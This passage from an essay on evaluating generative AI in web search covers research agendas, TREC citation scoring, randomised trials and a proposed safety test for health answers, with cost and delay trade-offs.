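The questions fall into four groups, and Shah and Bender suggest methods for each. For user learning, they propose observing people in their everyday surroundings, design sessions with users, and user studies that draw on cognitive psychology. For societal needs, they propose value sensitive design, which considers everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. They also propose value sensitive design for technical methods, along with user studies and randomised trials. For interfaces, they recommend building working versions and testing them in the lab and in ordinary use.

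| Group | Question | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User learning | What do people need to make sense of a subject with a generative model? | Partial: experiments compare what people learn, mostly from a single task |
| User learning | Which designs keep improving people's ability to judge information, and for whom? | Little: this needs long-term studies |
| User learning | How can people learn to recognise synthetic text and put it in context? | Little: detectors can count synthetic pages but are unsafe for judging one page |
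| User learning | How much control and friction should people have? | Partial: marking doubtful numbers helped people catch errors |
| Societal needs | How could search be a public good instead of a source of profit? | Partial: a European pilot index exists |
| Societal needs | How could shared governance slow the spread of hate and misinformation? | Little: mostly proposals |
| Technical methods | How can developers detect and reduce bias in answers? | Partial: audits measure source reliability and one-sided answers |
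| Technical methods | How does reducing bias affect relevance and other qualities? | Little for generated answers |
| Technical methods | How can ranking and text generation work together? | Most progress: RAG is now standard, though citation errors persist |
| Interface and transparency | How can a summary cover many documents and still show where its claims came from? | Partial: links are common but don't always support the claims |
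| Interface and transparency | Which layouts lead people from a summary back to its sources? | Partial: links bring more clicks, but also more trust in bad links |
| Interface and transparency | How can transparency suit the person and the task? | Little |
| Interface and transparency | How should results show when someone wrote or updated a document? | Little: outdated sources still cause many errors |

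Researchers have made the most progress on questions they can study in a single session with volunteers, and the least on those that need years of observation or a company's cooperation. The question about dates is an exception, since it has seen little progress even though it seems easy to study. A date beside the link would have shown that the article Copilot cited about bird flu was from 2006.

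Bias can start before a model writes anything. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, cites earlier findings that retrieval software favours short, superficial sources. It also cites an experiment by Sharma and co-authors in which conversational search made people more likely to look for information that agreed with them, a tendency called selective exposure. The effect was strongest when the system reinforced what they already thought. Checking the finished answer for prejudiced wording would miss both problems.

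Research in some subfields has barely started. *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026) describes the workshop as an "initial exploration" to help build a research agenda, although students and academics had been using such tools for years.

### Four conditions for beneficial use

Shah and Bender also set four conditions that a use of a language model in search would have to meet to be beneficial and safe:

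- Only the form of the language matters, and its content is unimportant.
- The fluency and coherence of the text wouldn't mislead anyone.
- Someone could identify and filter out harmful biases and hateful content.
- The developer built the model without data theft, exploitative labour or extravagant use of energy and water.

The most convincing example they found was asking ChatGPT for computer code, which they regard as a kind of machine translation because the request already describes what the program should do. But generated code can have security holes that don't show when it runs, and may raise copyright problems. People also don't always test it, as Stack Overflow's volunteers discovered.

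Shah and Bender's other example is a search for a half-remembered film title. Fluent wording does no harm here because the user can easily check the title. But the model could still match a description to a name in a way that reflects a prejudice. They also ask whether the convenience of such searches justifies the cost of building the model.

Taken literally, the condition about form would rule out nearly all searches, since people search for content. It also doesn't fit the examples, because a programmer cares whether the code works and a film fan wants the right film. In each example, checking the answer takes less effort than finding it. That would be a better condition, and many health questions would not meet it.

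The condition about data, labour and energy can't help a company decide which questions its model should answer, because it applies to the model as a whole. A model trained on pirated books would fail the condition whether it was asked about film titles or cancer treatments. The condition works better as a separate requirement for developers. Energy use is now a weak objection to short answers.

### What an ideal search system would do

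In 2022 Shah and Bender had drawn up a more ambitious list. They wanted a search system to:

- support all 16 information-seeking strategies and let people move between them
- carry what it learns in one exchange over to the next
- work with different devices, languages and ways of asking, including gestures
- support 20 "search intentions" that other researchers had identified, such as obtaining a specific item or only part of one
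- show where information comes from and how the system ranked or combined it
- help people get better at judging information
- be free of economic structures that let commercial interests pass for objective information

Chatbots are now good at keeping track of a conversation and accepting speech, pictures and many languages. They are much weaker at showing how they chose and combined their sources. A search engine funded by advertising fails the last requirement on Shah and Bender's list, with or without a language model. Shah and Bender acknowledged that the search engines of the time didn't meet the whole list either, so the list is a goal for designers and can't serve as a test for launching a product.

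They also expected companies to go ahead anyway, and asked them to at least tell people about the system's limits, the data behind it, the commercial forces that shape its results, its potential to amplify bias, and how to get redress. An outsider could check most of these in a day, but checking redress would require a real complaint, like those of the German publisher and doctor whom Google's answers confused with other people.

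### Rival agendas

Sadeddine and colleagues organise their agenda around the people and organisations affected, and count 15 challenges:

| Who faces them | Challenges |
|---|---|
| People who create content | Copyright; lack of payment; loss of readers; personal information in training data |
| People who use the systems | Overreliance; psychological effects; ownership of the output; personal data in prompts |
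| Companies that provide the systems | Liability; security; poisoned data; model collapse |
| Society | Bias; mass manipulation of opinion; environmental impact |

The thirteen questions leave out several things that should be known before deployment, including payment, privacy and security. For example, a person worried about cholesterol might type a few words into a search engine but paste a whole blood test into a chatbot. Some providers' terms allow them to use prompts to develop their models, so the provider may keep the test results.

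Sadeddine and colleagues look for remedies in technology, law and "LLM literacy", the habit of checking answers and using them with care. They doubt that warnings will help much, because they expect people to click them away like cookie banners. They argue that most of the challenges, such as copyright and scams, are older problems that language models amplify. One challenge is partly new, which is that a search tool could draw so many readers away from websites that it destroys its own supply of information.

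In *Search and Society*, Mitra (2024), then at Microsoft Research, argues that the field has focused on fair ranking and hallucination while largely ignoring the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. If one company controls what a billion people read, making its answers more accurate doesn't reduce that control. Researchers who only ask how to make a system fairer may also never ask whether anyone should build it.

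The criticism about the ecosystem is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because researchers have since measured lost visits, synthetic pages and feedback loops. The criticism about power still holds. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) points to governments as well as companies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate certain ideas about race and sex, and Chinese rules require models to respect "core socialist values". An accuracy test on ordinary questions could miss this kind of influence.

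They propose letting marginalised communities change the platforms they use, instead of merely consulting them about designs that engineers control. They deliberately leave the details to those communities. That is consistent with the proposal, but it leaves open the hard problem of what to do if a group that spreads false claims about vaccines also calls itself a community and asks to change the results.

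*A Research Vision for Web Search on Emerging Topics* (2025) has a similar social goal, an informed public, but focuses on subjects where knowledge is still changing. It suggests that researchers should try to improve today's search tools and also look beyond them.

### Search as a public service

Shah (2022), in *Information Access’s Changing Models from the Library of Alexandria to Google*, argues that societies have treated access to information as a public good for most of history and commercialised it only recently. *Situating Search* likewise calls for a "modern, public information system". Anyone can download a language model, but the main obstacle to building such a system is the index, because crawling the web and keeping the copies up to date is expensive.

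The most advanced attempt is the Open Web Index, which 14 European organisations built between September 2022 and February 2026 with €8.5 million from the European Union. OpenWebSearch.EU, the project behind it, reports that it crawled about 39 billion web addresses in 185 languages. Computing centres in several countries share the work, so no single organisation hosts all of it. CERN's *European project to make web search more open and ethical* describes the June 2025 release of a pilot version.

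The OpenWebSearch.EU index isn't yet a public alternative to Google. It is smaller than commercial indexes, and legal uncertainty limits it to research. According to OpenWebSearch.EU's *42 months in the making*, the team is still working on a search page and an API that would let other programs search the index. A study commissioned by the project predicts a net benefit of about €4.5 billion over ten years, but this depends on funding the project doesn't have. Meanwhile, a European search API called Staan is filling a gap left by Google and Microsoft (ten Houten, 2026, *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft*).

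A public index would let researchers give two systems the same pages and see which one reports them better, which is impossible when each company searches its own private index. But the index wouldn't stop a language model from misreading a page, and a government that paid for it might try to influence it.

### Scoring the answers

A test needs to score separately whether the sources support an answer and whether the answer includes what the reader needs. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations run by the American standards institute NIST, measures both. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

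Judges compare each sentence with the page it cites and give 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose a system writes three sentences about a hospital's advice nurse:

- "Patients can call at any hour." The cited page confirms that patients can call, but only until 8 p.m. (0.5)
- "The number is on your insurance card." The cited page agrees. (1)
- "Calls are free." There is no citation. (0)

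Citation precision is the average score per citation, and citation recall is the average score per sentence:

precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

recall = (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5

A system can improve precision or recall at the expense of the other. If it deleted the citation after the first sentence, precision would rise to 1 but recall would fall to 0.33, and the reader would be no better off. But *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) points out that when a sentence has several citations, dropping a bad one can raise precision without changing recall.

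Neither score measures truth or reveals omissions. To find omissions, TREC's judges list the facts that a good answer must contain and count how many the answer states in full. If the required facts about the advice nurse are the phone number, the hours and who may call, an answer that leaves out only who may call scores two thirds, however good its citations are.

In the 2025 evaluation, the best of the 20 systems scored entirely by people included only 39% of the essential facts in its answers. The 22 questions were broad and answers were limited to 400 words, so nobody should expect 100%, and newer systems may do better. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers, that system scored 48%. GPT-4.1 ranked the systems in much the same order as people did, but gave higher scores. Developers can therefore use a model to compare two versions of a product, but people should decide whether it meets a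 fixed safety threshold.

### Repeated runs

Because answers to the same question vary, testing each question once isn't enough. If a system gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. Testers need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) advises repeating citation measurements and reporting their uncertainty. Sielinski put the same 200 queries per topic to three AI search products every day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. In one sample about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6.0%, but the 95% confidence intervals (5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%) overlap, so the lead is not clear. Sielinski works for IQRush, a company with an interest in how brands appear in AI answers, but his advice applies to safety tests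 too.

### Trials with people

A good answer helps only if people understand it and act on it, so the best evidence comes from randomised trials. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland to use either Microsoft Copilot or Google. They solved problems for imaginary patients, such as a man in a wheelchair who wanted a travel allowance. Two physiotherapists scored the participants' replies without knowing which tool each person had used.

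Average accuracy was almost the same, at 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google, but the gap was much larger on some tasks. Copilot's users were more likely to name the right service for arranging care for an elderly person (84% compared with 58%). They seemed less likely to find the right telephone number for someone who struggled with English (64% compared with 79%), though that difference could be due to chance.

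The scoring probably favoured Copilot, because the physiotherapists gave points for correct information but didn't deduct any for errors, and replies from Copilot's users were typically more than twice as long. A person who pasted in five services, two of them wrong, could score as well as someone who listed only the three correct ones, so a safety test should deduct points for false statements.

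Trials can also measure effects on other websites. The experiment that hid AI Overviews from some people counted the visits that publishers lost. A company could also record which sites lost visits, and whether readers who would have gone to a hospital's page visited any website.

### A test for health questions

Research on medical advice shows that companies can't rely much on existing evidence. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies of tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, and all four tested older software that follows fixed rules.

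Before a system is used for medical triage, it has to be tested with real people, who might leave out the decisive symptom. Results on written cases look encouraging, but those cases supply the symptoms. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, 27 of 30 verdicts from three platforms matched the correct level of urgency, and each of the ten cases was a ready-made description. The symptom checker run by Britain's National Health Service asked up to 22 questions about a case, while ChatGPT asked one question in one case and Gemini asked none.

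Suppose a search company wants to put generated answers above its results for health questions. It could begin with 600 real questions from its records, stripped of personal details, with extra ones about emergencies. Before anyone sees a generated answer, doctors, pharmacists and a librarian would write down the essential facts for each question, any statements that would be dangerous in an answer, and the right level of care.

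The system then answers every question ten times, with small changes in wording. If any answer tells someone with an emergency to stay at home, the test stops until the company has fixed the cause. With 100 emergency questions, this stage checks 1,000 answers. Even if none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or higher if answers to the same question tend to fail together. Passing this stage therefore justifies only going on to a trial.

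The trial randomly assigns people to one of three groups:

- ordinary search results with no generated answer
- the same results with the generated answer on top
- the same results with a page from the national health service on top

The group given the official page matters because a generated answer could beat ordinary search and still be worse than simply showing people that page. A small extra group could answer from their own knowledge, as a control group did in *Consulting Dr. Google*, to show whether searching helps at all.

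Each person gets six imaginary cases and decides what to do. The main outcome is the share of unsafe decisions, which are those that delay urgent care or include something the experts listed as dangerous. Everyone receives the correct advice at the end. The trial should include enough older people, people with low health literacy and people searching in a second language to report each group's results separately.

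The company also needs to decide in advance how much extra risk would rule out a release. If it wants to exclude an increase of *d* in the share of unsafe decisions, the number of independent decisions per group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the share of unsafe decisions with ordinary search. With these constants, a system that is worse by *d* has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and an equally safe one has a 90% chance. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), people with a search engine and no AI tools got 88% of 600 British public-health questions right, so 10% is a reasonable guess for *p*. Wrong answers aren't always unsafe, so a small pilot should check this guess. If *d* is one percentage point, the formula gives about 18,900 decisions. One person's decisions tend to be similar, so the trial might need 50% more, or about 4,700 people per group.

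Other outcomes would guard against misleading success:

| Outcome | Reason to measure it |
|---|---|
| Needless emergency visits | A system could look safe by sending everyone to hospital |
| Essential facts stated, minus false ones | Long replies shouldn't score well just for their length |
| Confidence in unsafe decisions | Confident people are less likely to look further |
| Time per decision | Saved time is a main benefit |
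| Visits to other sites | Publishers bear this cost |

An independent board of clinicians, a statistician and a patients' representative would review the results halfway through the trial. It would stop the trial if unsafe decisions were about 1.2 percentage points more common with generated answers than with ordinary search, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It could not stop the trial early for good results, because detecting rare harms requires the full sample. At the end, the company could release the feature only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase was below one point, which means the measured increase would have to be less than about 0.4 points.

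### What the test would cost

Simmich and colleagues paid their participants an average of £5.50. At that rate, paying 14,200 people would cost about £78,000. Clinicians' time and finding people who don't normally take online surveys would add to this, but the total would still be small for a search company.

The company should also publish an account of who gains and loses from the feature itself. For a million health questions, it might look like this:

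| Who | Gain or loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Time saved, if each answer saves a minute | 16,700 hours |
| Searchers | Extra unsafe decisions, if their share rises by 0.1 points | 1,000 |
| Other websites | Visits lost, at the rate in the experiment that hid Overviews | 230,000 |
| Company | Electricity, at Google's median for a short answer | 240 kilowatt-hours |

The amounts for searchers are assumptions that the trial would replace with measurements. Adding everything up in pounds would hide the most important choice, which is how many saved hours could justify one unsafe decision. A company shouldn't make that choice alone, because other people bear the risk.

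### Effects that appear only at scale

A trial with 14,200 people can't show whether medical sites will stop publishing, or whether answers will start to draw on pages copied from earlier answers. These effects depend on millions of people using the system for months or years. Nobody can therefore provide the full knowledge that some critics demand before release.

A staged release that shows generated answers to a random 1% of people would reveal rare errors but little about the effect on publishers, because every site would still get visits from the other 99%. To measure that effect, the company could instead choose 100 health topics and turn on generated answers for a random 50. After a year, researchers could compare visits, new pages and the share of synthetic sources between the two sets.

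This experiment would be imperfect. A site that lost money on migraine might also cut its pages on shingles, and other companies' chatbots would affect both sets of topics. Some changes, such as volunteers gradually leaving, could take longer than a year. The company would have to say in advance which results would make it withdraw the answers, and keep the ordinary results page good enough to go back to.

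### Delay and products already in use

Delaying deployment can also harm people. In *Impact of a mobile reference application*, 37 hospital staff in Italy and France looked up technical facts about pacemakers and similar implants. They got 80% of questions right with AI search, taking less than a minute per question, compared with 57% in more than four minutes per question with their usual methods. If such a tool were withheld for a year, staff would work more slowly and less accurately during that time.

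The same staff got 96% right with an app made for the task, just as quickly as with AI search. This was a small pilot study of one specialised task, but it shows that traditional search isn't the only alternative to a general chatbot.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long a flaw would otherwise last. Let *p* be the chance that the test finds a serious flaw, *H* the daily harm from that flaw, and *T* the number of days it would last without the test. Let *B* be the daily benefit of a good system and *D* the delay in days. The test is worth its delay if:

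p × H × T > (1 − p) × B × D

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw, *H* equals *B*, and the test takes 60 days. If the flaw would otherwise last a year, the left side is 73 and the right side is 48, so testing first is better. If users would report it within a month, the left side is only 6, so releasing at once is better. The case for testing first is strongest for health, because someone who waits too long to see a doctor may never connect the delay with a search, whereas people quickly notice a broken link.

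The remaining objection is that billions of people already use these systems. Sadeddine and colleagues conclude that language models are "here to stay", and suggest that the public race for users probably spurred their development. They also describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who act early don't yet understand a technology's effects, while those who wait find that everyone has adopted it.

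Companies replace their models every few months, however, so there is always another release to test. They can also study a product after launch by hiding its answers from a random group of users. The dilemma is less severe for a feature that a company can switch off than for a road network. But it gets worse as publishers close and people forget other ways to search.

### Access to company data

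Outsiders can pay survey participants and collect answers, but only the company has records of what people typed, what they saw and what they did next. Mitra points out that very few studies of fairness in search use such records or run experiments on live systems, mainly because academics can't get access. A company's own audit may also underestimate bias if it relies on personal details from people who sign in, because those users are loyal and unusually satisfied.

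*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed records of 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker, where people could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a chatbot. The records included symptoms, the recommended level of care and what people said they would do next. Because people chose their own tool, a difference between the two groups might reflect the kind of people who chose each tool rather than the tool's effect. A company that assigned the tools randomly would learn far more about their effects from the same number of sessions.

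Sadeddine and colleagues expect the European Union's Digital Services Act to cover chatbots that work as search engines. Providers whose chatbots have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU would have to assess the risks these systems create and propose ways to reduce them. The act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study such risks.

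Health searches are among the most private records a company holds, and removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. Researchers could work on a secure computer run by the company or a public body, and take away only totals and statistics. An independent body should choose the projects, and the company should be able to check the results for private information but not block their publication.
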